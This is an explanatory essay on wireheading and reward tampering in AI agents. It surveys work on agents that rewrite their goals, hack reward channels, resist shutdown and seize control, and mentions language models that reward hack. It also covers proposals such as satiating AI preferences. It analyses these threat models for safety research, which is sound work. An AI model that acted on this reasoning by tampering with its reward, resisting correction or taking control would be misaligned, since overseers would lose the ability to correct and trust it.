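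The drawback of this design is that the agent can act inconsistently. If the correction came later, the agent might spend many steps pushing rocks into the goal area and then have to clear them out to make room for diamonds. The agent also doesn't try to protect a good reward function from accidents. Everitt and colleagues say the choice depends on whether it matters more for the agent to guard its reward function or for the user to be able to change it.

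Some common learning methods may already differ in whether they take account of later changes to the agent. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses of two classic methods, SARSA and Q-learning. SARSA learns from the action the agent actually takes next, so some versions may take account of these changes. Q-learning assumes the agent will take the best available action next, so it may naturally ignore them.

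Another design avoids the choice by having the agent find out which function is correct. If the agent knows that the user is trustworthy, it goes straight to them, because the correction tells it what to collect. But Everitt and colleagues warn that it might seek information too forcefully, for example by interrogating the user. It may also dismiss a correction it should accept if its designers misjudge how people's feedback relates to what those people want.

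### What rating by the present function doesn't fix

A present-function agent won't rewrite its scoring rule, but it may still give it misleading input. Suppose the cleaning robot's rule gives 10 points when a photograph of the floor shows no dirt and subtracts one point for the effort of cleaning. Cleaning earns 9, but covering the camera earns 10 because the black photograph shows no dirt. The agent predicts both results, scores them with its present function, and covers the camera.

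The robot might hesitate to cover the camera if it also needed it to find its way around, since blinding itself could lose it points later. Everitt and colleagues note that this no longer applies when the scoring rule has its own camera, because the robot can cover that one and still see.

Hibbard proposed rating the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its observations. A robot that has just covered the camera still believes that the floor is dirty, so covering the camera does not raise its score. But the scoring rule has to interpret those beliefs correctly. Suppose the robot records 90 percent confidence that the floor is clean as the pair (0.9, 0.1), and after further training records it as (0.1, 0.9). A rule written for the old format would interpret the new pair as 90 percent confidence that the floor is dirty.

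A bad reward function is still bad if the agent protects it. If the function gives full reward for a floor that only looks clean, a cleaning robot will sweep the dirt under the rug and resist any correction to the function that it foresees. Everitt and colleagues say that their designs leave open how to specify a good reward function.

Their results also assume that the function affects the world only through the agent's actions. That assumption fails if other people can inspect the function. Suppose a neighbour offers to clean ten more rooms if the robot rewrites itself to care about the neighbour's garden. Ten clean rooms may be worth more under the robot's present function than its own future work, so it has a good reason to accept. Yampolskiy (2014), in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, reports a related finding by Orseau and Ring that an agent with a goal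 of its own would modify its code if the environment put enough pressure on it, while an agent that sought only to preserve its original code would not.

Yampolskiy concluded that wireheading remained an unsolved problem for rational self-improving agents above a certain capacity, although many people believed that such machines would choose not to wirehead. This is a reasonable warning about real systems, but the examples don't refute the argument that a utility maximiser judges a change of goal by its present goal. The robot accepts the neighbour's offer because the deal serves its present goal.

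### Changing a goal by accident

Few of these arguments apply to an agent that doesn't know it is changing itself. Suppose a robot has a good model of the computers around it but doesn't realise that one of the programs in the model is its own. It notices that its reward is high whenever a certain number in that program is high, so it sets the number to the maximum to get more reward. If that number is the rating that its planner gives to every plan, all plans now look equally good, and the robot has unknowingly changed its own goal.

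An agent can also fail to protect its goal because it never considers that the goal might change. Everitt and Hutter mention a system that introduces a subtle error into its reward function while improving its own code. They think such failures are often much worse than other accidents. A cleaning robot that breaks its arm leaves the room roughly as dirty as it would have been without a robot, while one with a corrupted goal may make things worse.

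In the late 1970s, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built Eurisko, a program that could change its own rules of thumb and goals to make interesting discoveries. Yampolskiy quotes Lenat's account of leaving it to run overnight and often finding it "dead" in the morning. It had changed its rules for judging results so that making no errors counted for as much as making new discoveries. It could then satisfy those rules by doing nothing for the rest of the night. An agent that rated the change by its old rules would have rejected it, since doing nothing produces no discoveries.

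### When one part tampers with another

The program Eurisko rated its rules by how often they contributed to good results. One rule appeared that did nothing except look for highly rated rules and add itself to the list of rules that had proposed them. It earned a very high rating because it seemed partly responsible for any good result.

A utility maximiser could in theory have the same problem. Suppose one part of it suggests plans, another predicts their results, a third rates those results and a fourth chooses a plan. The rating part might base its ratings only on the state of the world. But if the choosing part became very good at getting high ratings, it might pick actions that would cause the rating part to give inflated ratings later. It would then have a reason to prevent repairs to the rating part. The agent as a whole would wirehead even though its designers had given it a goal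 about the world.

However, this requires more than a powerful choosing part. If that part picks the plan with the highest current rating, future ratings don't affect its choice. A plan to damage the rating part would first need a high rating from that part while it still worked properly. The risk arises if the designers train the choosing part to collect high ratings over time, which makes it a small reward maximiser inside a larger agent. In Eurisko, the parasitic rule could succeed because the program kept scores for its own rules and let those rules edit the records.

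### Do trained networks want reward?

Real neural networks may resemble neither ideal. Engineers reward some of a network's behaviour rather than giving it an explicit goal to plan towards, and whatever goals it has come out of that training. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that selecting for high reward in training doesn't imply that a capable enough network will be a reward maximiser, though many people have assumed it does.

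Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. He then asks how training could produce one. Reward strengthens whatever computations the training method identifies as having led to it, but doesn't itself put the thought of reward into a network. If a robot gets reward for putting rubbish in a bin, the computations at work just before the reward probably concern rubbish, bins and how to move its arm. Training strengthens those computations, and the robot comes to care about putting rubbish away.

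Suppose this robot later becomes intelligent enough to understand that a person has been rewarding it by pressing a button. It could press the button itself, but it can predict that doing so would strengthen its tendency to press the button, and that it would then put away less rubbish. Since it cares about rubbish, it leaves the button alone. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because it is harder to see why a robot would want its cognition updated.

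He compares this to people and drugs. Most people know cocaine would strongly activate their brains' reward system, but they don't travel across the world to get some, because they care about other things and can predict that addiction would get in the way. This is the same reasoning that leads a present-function agent to reject a rewrite, except that the agent's goal came from training instead of a designer's code.

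Theorems guarantee that some learning methods will end up with the policy that earns the most reward, but Turner points out that they rely on conditions real agents can't meet, such as trying every available action. An agent that did so would soon destroy itself. A capable agent would explore more selectively and might never try the button.

Turner argues that selecting for high reward in training need not produce an agent that cares about reward, just as evolution selected for passing on genes without producing animals that care about passing on genes for its own sake. Training also selects for everything that goes along with reward. If a robot gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects just as strongly as for getting reward.

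This reply works best when the robot is rewarded if and only if it does the task. If a grader makes a mistake in one episode out of a hundred, a robot that always does the task gets full reward 99 times, while one that can find out what the grader will accept, and provide it, gets full reward 100 times. Training then slightly favours the second robot. Whether that matters depends on whether the robot discovers the grader's mistakes and whether the extra reward is worth the effort of exploiting them.

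Turner's argument also depends on when the robot first hits the button. If it does so by chance early in training, the reward will make it more likely to hit the button again. Turner accepts this and recommends keeping the button out of reach until the robot can understand what pressing it would do.

The human evidence is more mixed than the example of cocaine suggests. Turner thinks that some people care about reward for its own sake and many care about it a little. In a footnote, he considers a choice between eating pizza without pleasure and having the pleasure without the pizza. He expects that most people would take the pleasure unless they were very hungry. He doubts that pleasure is the same as reward in the brain, so the example doesn't show that people are reward optimisers. But it does weaken the claim that people care almost entirely about things in the world.

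An agent that doesn't want reward, and so refuses to press the button, might still try to control it. Turner quotes his colleague Quintin Pope, who expects that the AI would want to control the button to stop people from using it to change its values. Pope calls this seeking power rather than reward.

### A few presses of the button

*When is reward ever the optimization target?*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong in 2024, reports that the writer Gwern disputed Turner's view, holding that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. The clearest cases are programs that plan by predicting how much reward each course of action will bring. Turner added a note to his essay in 2023 saying it was about model-free policy gradient methods. These adjust a policy directly after each batch of rewards, without building an explicit model of the world to plan with.

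Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI systems that learn like the brain, considers a different kind of learner. Part of it learns to predict how much reward a situation will lead to, and the system chooses its plans using those predictions and a model of the world. In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes (2025) argues that after just a few presses of its reward button, such a system would come to want someone to press it again, as a person might come to want an addictive drug after a few doses.

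The system has to experience some button presses, not just be told that the button exists, much as people become addicted to drugs by taking them. It should also see each press, perhaps through a video feed, so that the same visible event comes right before every reward and the system learns to value that event. Any other sources of reward, such as a built-in curiosity drive, must be too weak to outweigh the button. Byrnes would also wait until the system understood the world well, so that it could plan how to get more presses.

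Byrnes rejects the objection that this would take millions of repetitions. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play Go, needed a huge number of rewards. But one delicious meal at a restaurant is enough to make a person want to return, and they can use what they already know about the world to book a table and work out which bus to take during roadworks.

Byrnes thinks both arguments are correct, since engineers could deliberately make an agent that wants the button even if, as Turner argues, not every trained agent will inevitably want it. Byrnes also suggests that trainers could avoid making such an agent by hiding the button and delivering the reward while the system is paused, so that it sees no button press to connect with the reward. For example, the system sends an email, the trainers pause it to read and score the email, and the reward then seems to the system to come from sending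 it.

The crucial difference is what the agent already wants when it first gets its reward from the button. Turner's robot refuses the button because it has spent its training putting away rubbish. Byrnes's system starts with its other drives turned down or removed. A commenter objected that people with addictions often want to stop wanting the drug, so an intelligent system might try to remove its own craving. Byrnes replied that people want this because the drug competes with their other desires, and he had specified a system without such competition. That answers the objection for his design, but a system with many strong aims from earlier training might still try to remove the craving.

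Byrnes also distinguishes wanting the button pressed from wanting reward. A hungry person gets reward from eating but wants the food, not the reward signal in their brain. His system likewise wants the button pressed, so he doesn't call its motive wireheading. He expects such systems to prefer keeping their current values even when changing them would bring more reward. But if the system took control of the button, it would also control what delivers its reward, which counts as seizing the reward channel in the broader sense. Byrnes expects the system to try to take control of the button once it is powerful enough, and calls the whole scheme "a terrible plan".

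### Where language models fit

Developers often train language models with the methods Turner had in mind. His robot learns to handle rubbish before it understands that anyone is rewarding it, but a language model has already been trained on text about reinforcement learning, graders and reward hacking before its own reinforcement learning begins. It can therefore produce a thought such as "the grader will probably check this" early on, and if an answer containing that thought scores well, training can strengthen both. Turner acknowledged in his essay that he hadn't yet analysed how earlier training on text would affect his argument.

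The same reading may also make a model less likely to tamper. A language model starts reinforcement learning with many habits and aims taken from human writing, along with the idea that a sensible person turns down an addictive drug. It can also reason in words about what a course of action would do to it. So it could, in principle, refuse to tamper for the reasons Turner gives. Whether it tampers or refuses probably depends on what its training rewards, and we can't tell which it will do from the theory alone.

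A language model doesn't normally see its reward, so it has no button press to become attached to. But it can often see what determines the score, such as a set of tests or a description of how someone will judge the answer. Byrnes expects a similar problem even if the button is hidden. He thinks a system trained on what its overseers can observe would learn to value seeming to complete the task, and would learn that getting caught is bad rather than that misbehaving is bad.

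A model that cares about passing its tests may have a reason to edit them, even if it has no interest in the number that the training program uses as reward. Such a model would not be a reward maximiser in the strict sense, but during ordinary training it will behave much like one. When the tests are sound, a model that wants to finish the task will also behave much the same way. To tell these models apart, experimenters have to create situations in which a model can pass the tests, get reward or finish the task only by giving up the other two.

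## The argument that a wireheading system would be inert

Some people expect that an AI system capable of hacking its own reward would do so and then stop acting. If they are right, the most capable systems would be useless but harmless.

The best-known version of this argument is a joke. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had imagined an AI that sets out to make paperclips and ends up turning the Earth into paperclip factories. *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence*, a 2018 blog post, reports that the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach replied in a tweet that no superintelligent AI would bother with a task "harder than hacking its reward function". He called this the Lebowski theorem after the film *The Big Lebowski*, whose hero does as little as he can.

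The post also quotes a forerunner, Stanisław Lem's novel *The Futurological Congress* (1971), in which a smart machine first works out whether it is easier to do its task or to get out of it. But Lem's machines aren't harmless, because they deceive people, and one kind pretends to be stupid so that everyone will leave it alone.

Spelled out, Bach's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A capable agent takes the cheapest route to its reward.
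2. Hacking the reward is cheaper than hard work in the world, including conquest.
3. Once the reward is at its maximum, nothing further motivates the agent.
4. Therefore, a capable agent hacks its reward and stops.

### The cheapest route

*The Lebowski Theorem*, a LessWrong post that attempts a charitable reading of the argument, considers an AI built to maximise the number of smiles its cameras count. The AI could turn the solar system into tiny smiley faces, but it could also feed its cameras pictures of smiles, raise the counter directly or edit its own source code. The last three options would be faster and more likely to work than the first, and they seem to have the same advantages over any other catastrophic plan one can think of. This is a good reason to expect a reward maximiser to hack its reward before it tries anything on a larger scale.

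The first two premises explain why the agent would choose the hack over conquest if it could have only one of them, but not why it would stop at the hack if doing more would bring more reward. A commenter on the post asked whether words like "bother" and "harder" assume a lazy AI. People avoid hard tasks partly because effort is unpleasant, but an idealised reward maximiser avoids effort only if the effort reduces its reward. Suppose that hacking brings it 100 points, and that a further precaution would add 5 points but use up 1. A person might not bother, but the agent would take the precaution because it would gain 4 points overall.

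The argument doesn't apply to a utility maximiser, because it doesn't count a hacked score as success. The LessWrong post replies, on Bach's side, that safety researchers seem inconsistent here. They say it is very hard to give an AI the right goal, yet they also expect a chess-playing AI to understand what winning really means so well that it rejects every way of cheating.

However, a utility maximiser doesn't need to understand what its designers meant in order to keep its goal. If training went wrong and gave an AI the goal of filling the universe with chessboards, it still wouldn't rewrite that goal, because doing so would lead to fewer chessboards. So the argument applies only to agents that pursue the reward signal itself, or that change their goals by accident.

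### A ceiling on intelligence

Building on Bach's joke, David Manheim argued in 2019 that an unsafe AI is far more likely to tamper with its reward than to pursue its objective through more distant changes to the world. Once it is smart enough to tamper with its reward, he reasoned, it has no use for more intelligence. Hackable rewards would therefore make AI somewhat safer, because systems would disable themselves before they became dangerous.

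When commenters questioned this, Manheim restated it as a point about training. No system starts out superintelligent, so at every earlier stage it has to keep getting smarter instead of finding an easy way to fake success. He wasn't sure that anyone could train a system to do this without having built it with safety in mind. *Artificial intelligence wireheading*, a question on an online forum, similarly predicts that an advanced AI would "brick" itself, meaning it would stop responding to commands and lose interest in everything else. The question adds that developers could put safeguards between the AI and its reward, but that these would become less effective as the AI became more intelligent.

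Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, also suggest that a wireheading agent might never become superintelligent. Manheim's reason is that the agent has already achieved its goal. Muehlhauser and Helm instead say, in a footnote about the reinforcement learning agents of their day, that such an agent doesn't model itself and so can't protect or improve its own hardware.

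These two reasons don't combine well. An agent that can deliberately find and change the source of its reward already knows something about how it itself works, and some of that knowledge would help it protect itself. Muehlhauser and Helm's reason also applies less well to language models, which learn a great deal about computers and AI training from their training data.

### Rewriting the expectation of survival

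The obvious weakness in the third premise is that someone could undo the hack. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the best policy for a reward maximiser includes making sure people can't switch it off.

A commenter on Manheim's argument replied that an agent that can rewrite its goal can presumably rewrite its expectations too. If it expects that it might be switched off, it could take over the universe to make itself safe, but it would be much easier to edit its predicted chance of survival to 100 percent. An agent willing to fake its success should also be willing to fake that prediction, and it would then have no reason to defend itself.

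Consider first an agent that has *seized the reward channel*, such as the blue-seeking robot with a screen in front of its camera. Suppose it expects a total reward of 100 if the screen stays and 0 if someone takes the screen away, and it thinks each is equally likely. Locking the door would raise the chance of keeping the screen to 90 percent, at a cost of 5. The robot compares its options using the expectations it has now:

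| Option | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Do nothing more | 0.5 × 100 = 50 |
| Lock the door | 0.9 × 100 − 5 = 85 |
| Edit its prediction to read 100 percent | 0.5 × 100 = 50 |

The robot locks the door because it predicts, when it makes its choice, that editing the prediction won't keep anyone out of the room. Another commenter noted that it is very easy to build an AI that behaves this way, because it only has to use its current expectations when it decides whether to change them. A reward maximiser can use its current expectations in the same way and still tamper with its reward, because its reward, unlike its predictions, comes from outside. The first commenter accepted the point for robots like this one, but said the argument was about agents that modify themselves.

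The argument is more plausible for an agent that has *altered its own goal*. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes an AI that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. The AI discovers a bug that lets it type a command that replaces its goal with a function that always returns 1.

Whether the AI would type the command depends on how it rates the future. Everitt, Filan and colleagues use the word *hedonistic* for an agent that rates each future moment by the goal it will have at that moment. If it makes the change, it expects

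1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ),

where γ is the discount rate. No goal in their model can pay more than 1 per step, so nothing beats this total, and they prove that making the change is optimal. A present-function agent that foresees the effect of the change refuses, because its future self would play worse chess. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already argued that such an agent would not choose to modify its goal. Everitt, Filan and colleagues proved a stronger result, that every optimal policy for it makes only harmless changes.

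The paper describes two possible outcomes for the hedonistic agent after it has changed its goal. The agent might care only about surviving to enjoy its reward, which could make it hard to stop, or it might not care whether anyone switches it off. The paper leaves open what determines which outcome occurs.

Whether the agent has reason to resist being switched off depends partly on the reward it counts for the time afterward. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 100. If the agent also counts 1 for each step after shutdown, being switched off after ten steps is still worth 100, so it has no reason to resist. If it counts 0 for those steps, shutdown at that point is worth only about 9.6, so it has a strong reason to resist.

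In the second case, editing its expectation of survival could make the agent inert after all. If it judges each change to itself by what it will believe afterwards, it can make itself certain that nobody will ever switch it off, and it would then have no reason to defend itself. But an agent might instead judge changes by its future goal and its present beliefs, as the hedonistic agent in the formal model does, since it can change its goal but not its beliefs. If that agent counted shutdown as 0, it would still have a reason to defend itself.

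The altered-expectation argument therefore fails for an agent that seizes its reward channel. It works for some agents that alter their own goals, but only if they judge changes by their future beliefs or make the changes by accident. If the new goal rates every future equally, including those in which the agent is off, the agent is already inert and doesn't need to edit its expectations.

### A small target

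At least one real program, Lenat's Eurisko, has disabled itself by changing its own rules, so this kind of failure is possible. But Eurisko wasn't planning for a future in which someone might restart it.

Another commenter on Manheim's argument thought that few advanced systems would end up this way. The commenter imagined an AI that wants electric current in a particular wire because current there had always accompanied reward during training. It could get the most current in the long run by taking over the universe, storing all the energy and feeding it slowly into the wire. A short-sighted AI might instead send a huge current through itself at once and burn out.

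Whether the AI prefers the burst to a steady current depends on how heavily it discounts future reward. Suppose the burst is worth 50 and is followed by nothing, while a steady current is worth 1 at every step forever. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the steady current is worth 10 in total, so the AI chooses the burst and burns itself out. With γ = 0.99, the steady current is worth 100, so the AI keeps the wire intact and has a reason to look after it.

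An AI might also destroy itself if it gained access to its own internals before it understood them. The commenter thought that both cases required rather unusual conditions, and compared relying on them to aiming a rocket at Mars and accidentally hitting the Moon. This is a judgement about which designs are likely, and nobody has measured how many would disable themselves. Still, developers who want an AI to carry out long projects have a reason to make it less short-sighted, which makes the burnout less likely.

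Even an AI that was going to disable itself could build a helper first. If the AI whose goal is current in its wire could write programs on another computer before it could edit itself, it might write a second AI to keep that current flowing. If the first AI later burned itself out, the second might recover the circuit boards from the rubbish and devote all its resources to protecting and powering them.

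A commenter on the LessWrong post explained why an AI might plan this. If it simply hacks its reward, people will switch it off within a few days. If it builds another AI to maximise its reward, it could keep that reward at the maximum until the sun burns out.

This objection applies to an agent that wants its signal to last. An agent that ends up with a goal that rates every future equally would have no reason to build a helper, though it might already have built one for some other purpose. The plan also requires the AI to give its helper a goal about the wire and make sure the helper doesn't hack its own reward instead, so the AI would face some of the same difficulties its developers had.

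### Developers would try again

Yampolskiy reports the view that machines able to reward themselves directly would do nothing useful, so nobody would have a reason to pay for them. But a developer can also change a useless system. For example, Lenat put Eurisko's reward function in a separate part of the code that the program couldn't modify. Yampolskiy expects such barriers to work for early systems, but he thinks a superintelligent system would probably break through them, get someone else to do it, or pressure its designers.

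In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) found that adding a single action could keep simple agents from learning a task. The agents had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a grid world. They also had three artificial needs, a little like hunger, that grew over time. They could relieve these needs by seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors, and each drop in need earned them reward, which was meant to help them learn the task. Metoyer gave some agents an extra action that reset all three needs to zero. Of the 80 agents trained without this action, 71 learned the task, compared with 2 of the 80 trained with it.

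The agents that could reset their needs kept those needs low, but they were not inert. They wandered almost at random for most of the 640 available steps. They picked up the key in 73 to 92 percent of episodes but opened the door in only 14 to 17 percent.

They hadn't found the best route to reward, either. Satisfying the needs could earn an agent at most 0.75 in an episode, while resetting them once or twice and also reaching the goal would have earned at least 1.46. The experiment therefore shows that an easy source of satisfaction can prevent a simple learner from discovering a better route to reward, not that capable agents choose to stop once they have all the reward they can get.

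Metoyer then penalized the agents for each reset. In the setting where he varied the penalty, 1 of 20 agents solved the task with no penalty, 3 of 20 with a penalty of 0.01, and all 20 with a penalty of 0.1. Seven of the last 20 still reset their needs at least once per episode on average, but this no longer stopped them from doing the task. Metoyer had predicted that a penalty of 0.1 would be too small to help.

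A more advanced system could be harder to fix, but its developers would have much more money at stake. One commenter on Manheim's argument expected that if the first superintelligent AI disabled itself, people who already had everything they needed to build it would try again within a few weeks, unless the failure was spectacular enough to frighten everyone into stopping. Another agreed that the builder would probably try a different design, and wrote that the builder would ideally keep making wireheading harder until the AI killed the builder and wireheaded itself, hopefully without killing everyone else. All of this is speculation. Repeated fixes might also train a system to hide its tampering instead of giving it up.

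### Could safety research remove a brake?

Manheim concluded that if hackable rewards stop AI systems from becoming dangerous, then research that makes systems uninterested in tampering with their rewards removes that protection. An AI might then reach human-level intelligence with its other flaws intact and start looking for loopholes in the remaining safeguards.

Manheim compared those safeguards to codes in cryptography. It is easy to invent a code that you can't break yourself, but very hard to invent one that nobody else can break. A moderate amount of safety research might therefore be more dangerous than very little, because it would let systems become capable without making them safe. He called this the most speculative part of his argument. He later suggested that it might apply even to work on safer self-driving cars, if people did that work badly.

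One commenter replied that people want AI systems to do things other than hack their rewards. If a system starts hacking, its developers will look for ways to stop it, with or without safety researchers' help, and this probably won't slow them down much. Manheim answered that he had mostly wanted to raise a point he hadn't seen anyone discuss.

The objection is convincing. Lenat needed Eurisko to make discoveries, so he had a practical reason to fix it even if he never thought of it as dangerous. Language models have also become far more capable since 2019 while continuing to reward hack. According to Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*, Claude Opus 4.6 still reward hacks on impossible tasks and sometimes on possible ones. These models can cheat on some tasks and learn useful skills from others, so hackable rewards haven't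 stopped them from becoming more capable.

### Satisfying a system on purpose

*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, also proposes deliberately using an AI's interest in reward. Developers would give the AI things it wants that are easy to provide, such as a high score, unless they caught it undermining their control. The aim is for the AI to keep working but have little to gain from a takeover.

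Suppose an AI wants only things that its developers can easily provide. They promise it 99 percent of the value it could get from a successful takeover, and it is 90 percent confident that they will keep the promise. If getting caught would leave it with nothing, it should attempt a takeover only when it puts its chance of success above 0.99 × 0.9, or about 89 percent.

Under the "spillway" proposal, developers would train a model to want a high score on its current task, in the hope that any reward hacking during training would strengthen this fairly harmless desire instead of a more dangerous one. After release, they would tell the model that it will get the maximum score whatever it does. A model that can't fix a program would then have no reason to fake a pass, and could tell the user that it had failed.

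Both proposals assume that a trained model has motives besides reward, which contradicts the premise that nothing would move it once its reward was at the maximum. If it also wants to help people, satisfying its desire for reward might let it do better work. It might also become lazy, for example by giving up on a program after several failed tests when the prospect of reward would have kept it trying. If it has ambitious goals, it could concentrate on those. Redwood Research gives the example of an AI whose motives are 90 percent easy to satisfy and 10 percent ambitious. Once its developers have satisfied the easy ones, almost all its remaining motivation is ambitious, though it would still have a strong reason to avoid getting caught.

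## The argument that a wireheading system would seize control

A reward maximiser that has fixed its score at the maximum can't raise it any further, but it can still lose it. Someone might restore the old scoring program or switch the machine off. Several researchers therefore expect such a system to defend its score, and to take power from people if it is capable enough. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

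1. An agent that has seized its reward channel still wants the signal to stay high in the future.
2. People may switch the agent off or repair the channel.
3. The more control the agent has over people and its surroundings, the less likely they are to succeed.
4. No level of safety is quite enough, because some risk to the signal always remains.
5. Therefore, an agent that is capable of taking control takes it.

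The agent only needs to see control as a way to keep its reward high, even if it doesn't dislike people or enjoy power. But the premises leave out the risk of the attempt, and an agent that tries to take control and fails may lose everything it had.

### From collecting reward to staying alive

According to *Delusion Box*, a reference entry on LessWrong, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued early on that an idealised reinforcement learner would find ways to control its reward channel and then stop doing what its users were trying to train it to do. Ring and Orseau made a similar argument formally in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), using a "delusion box" that lets an agent control what it observes.

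"Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" considers four idealised agents with access to a box that can alter their observations. One collects reward, one pursues a goal that it recognises from its observations, one tries to predict its next observation, and one tries to learn as much as possible about its environment. The reward collector sets the box to show it the maximum reward of 1 at every step. It can start doing this before it is sure that the box exists. If it expects an average reward of r without the box, it will start using the box at the latest when its confidence that the box exists passes 1/(2 − r), which is two thirds for r = 0.5.

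The goal-seeker uses the box to show itself the observations that would mean success, if this is quicker than succeeding. The predictor makes the box show something easy to predict. Only the knowledge-seeker avoids relying on the box, because it learns nothing about the world from observations it has made up itself.

The goal-seeker deceives itself because its goal refers only to what it observes. Hibbard proposed defining the goal over the agent's model of the world instead. This requires an accurate model, but he pointed out that an agent without one would have simpler problems than wireheading. For example, it might mistake a pistol for a hair dryer and shoot itself while trying to dry its hair.

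So far, the agents risk nothing by using the box because nothing can harm them. Ring and Orseau next let the environment rewrite an agent's code. They compared the reward collector with a *survival agent*, which scores 1 at each step while its code is unchanged and 0 otherwise. For simplicity, they assumed the only possible change would turn the agent into a simpleton that always takes the same action and sets the box to show 0. The reward collector then gets 1 at every step while its code is intact and 0 once the simpleton has replaced it. Its score always matches the survival agent's, so the best plan for one is also the best plan for the other.

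This agent can also detect threats while using the box, because it only has to forge its reward and can still receive accurate information about everything else. The goal-seeker and the predictor have to replace their observations, so they can't use the box and watch for threats at the same time.

The result supports the idea that an agent with a perfect score would care about its own survival, but it comes from a special case, and surviving doesn't always require conquest. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the survival agent's code for one step whenever it takes a certain action. They argue that the agent would eventually stop taking that action permanently, and would never find out if it later became harmless. Such an agent might be timid. They also mention hiding and negotiating, as well as eliminating threats, as ways a goal-seeker could reach a safe place to use its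 box.

### Why an agent would look for the channel

Ring and Orseau assume their agents have already explored enough to suspect that there is a box. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in a 2022 paper, *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*, that an advanced agent would have reason to investigate where its reward comes from. Cohen explains the argument in an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

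He imagines a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, showing how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as its reward. The number on the box is always correct, so the designers have chosen a perfect measure. But the agent's experience fits equally well with the idea that its reward could be the number on the box or the number the camera reads.

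Cohen gives six assumptions under which this ambiguity leads to disaster:

1. The agent can form hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person can.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it understands the value of finding out which hypothesis is right.
3. It doesn't start out thinking that the box is a far more plausible source of reward than the camera.
4. Experiments cost it little.
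5. Some of the actions open to it would let it take over the world.
6. It can beat less capable opponents, including people, in a contest that it is possible to win.

Under the first four assumptions, the agent runs a test, such as holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward matches the number on the paper, so it learns that its reward depends on what the camera sees and not on the box. Under the last two assumptions, it can then take permanent control of what the camera sees.

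Whether the third assumption holds depends heavily on the task. Cohen thinks it fails for a program that only plays chess. "I get reward when I win" is a much simpler explanation than one involving a planet, a computer and people who could interfere with it. The program would also have trouble testing the second explanation through chess moves. The assumption is more plausible for an agent whose work already requires it to understand cameras and computers.

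An interviewer asked whether trainers could hold up the paper themselves and tell the agent that these rewards don't count. Cohen replied that they would need a signal, such as a button, to mark those cases. The agent could then conclude that its reward is whatever the camera sees when nobody is pressing the button. Such tricks make the camera explanation more complicated, and Cohen would like researchers to find out whether enough tricks could rule that explanation out.

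Cohen also answers Turner's objection that training on reward needn't produce an agent that wants reward. An agent that has to play a series of unfamiliar video games can't know in advance what each game requires, so it has to learn this from something it observes, such as the score. Cohen argues that an agent can always interfere with any observation from which it learns its goal. That is true, but an agent gains from forging the score only if it wants the score itself. If it treats the score as evidence of what someone wants, it would learn nothing from a score it had forged.

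### How safe is safe enough?

*Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, a University of Oxford article about the 2022 paper, describes an agent that gets reward when its camera detects a smile. The agent glues a photograph of a smiling person to the camera, and then might eliminate any real person who could remove the photograph. Cohen argues that the agent could always use more energy to protect the camera better. It would even guard against an unlikely comet strike. People also need energy, for example to grow food, so they would be competing with the agent for it.

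Cohen told the Hear This Idea interviewers that the agent would reduce its chance of ever losing its maximum reward from one in a million to one in ten million if it could.

Bostrom described a similar outcome in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to John Danaher's commentary on the book, published by the think tank IEET, Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to maximise its future reward signal. The AI clamps the signal at full strength, then takes over all available resources to keep it there. Bostrom calls this *infrastructure profusion*, in which an AI builds an enormous amount of equipment to serve a goal that looked harmless.

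This part of the argument needs a qualification. When an interviewer asked Cohen why the agent wouldn't rewrite its own code, he said that an agent almost certain of getting maximum reward forever would be wary of doing anything new, such as taking its computer apart, in case something went wrong. The same caution should apply to new defences, so an agent that is already very safe will add one only if it removes more risk than it creates. A war with humanity could easily create more risk than it removes, though a comet shield built after the agent has won might not.

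Using other AI systems as guards may not work if they are reward maximisers too. Cohen thinks the agent could offer to secure maximum reward for all of them, and they would have no reason to refuse. A guard that wanted something else, such as keeping people safe, would have good reason to turn the offer down.

### Working for the button, then taking it

*Reward button alignment* describes an AI system that wants someone to press its reward button and may be very useful until it can seize the button. Byrnes imagines giving it $100,000 and promising to press the button if he can withdraw $1 billion from its account. He would first spend a year checking for law-breaking and other "funny business". If the system trusted him and had no way to take the button, it would have a good reason to earn the money honestly. Byrnes admits that a system able to earn $1 billion by itself could probably take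 the button too.

Byrnes isn't sure what the system would do with power. It might force people to press the button over and over, drug them so that they want to, or build a robot to press it. It might also make more buttons and connect them all to itself. He thinks it would probably want to wipe out most or all people if it could, to stop them from interfering, but it might instead "domesticate" humans into a species of enthusiastic button pressers.

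The uncertainty arises because the system plans using what it has learned to value so far, and it has never been in a position to do any of these things. Its values might extend to the new situation unexpectedly. They might also change after it acts, too late to undo a decision such as modifying itself. Byrnes is more confident that its goals would be incompatible with people keeping power in the long term, because people could use that power to destroy reward buttons.

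### When taking control is worth the risk

A simple example illustrates how the decision depends on the agent's patience. Suppose a cleaning robot has hacked its score and gets the maximum reward of 1 at every step. At each step, people undo the hack with probability *h*, after which the robot gets nothing. The robot could instead try to take control. The attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the robot then gets 1 at every step forever. Otherwise, it gets nothing.

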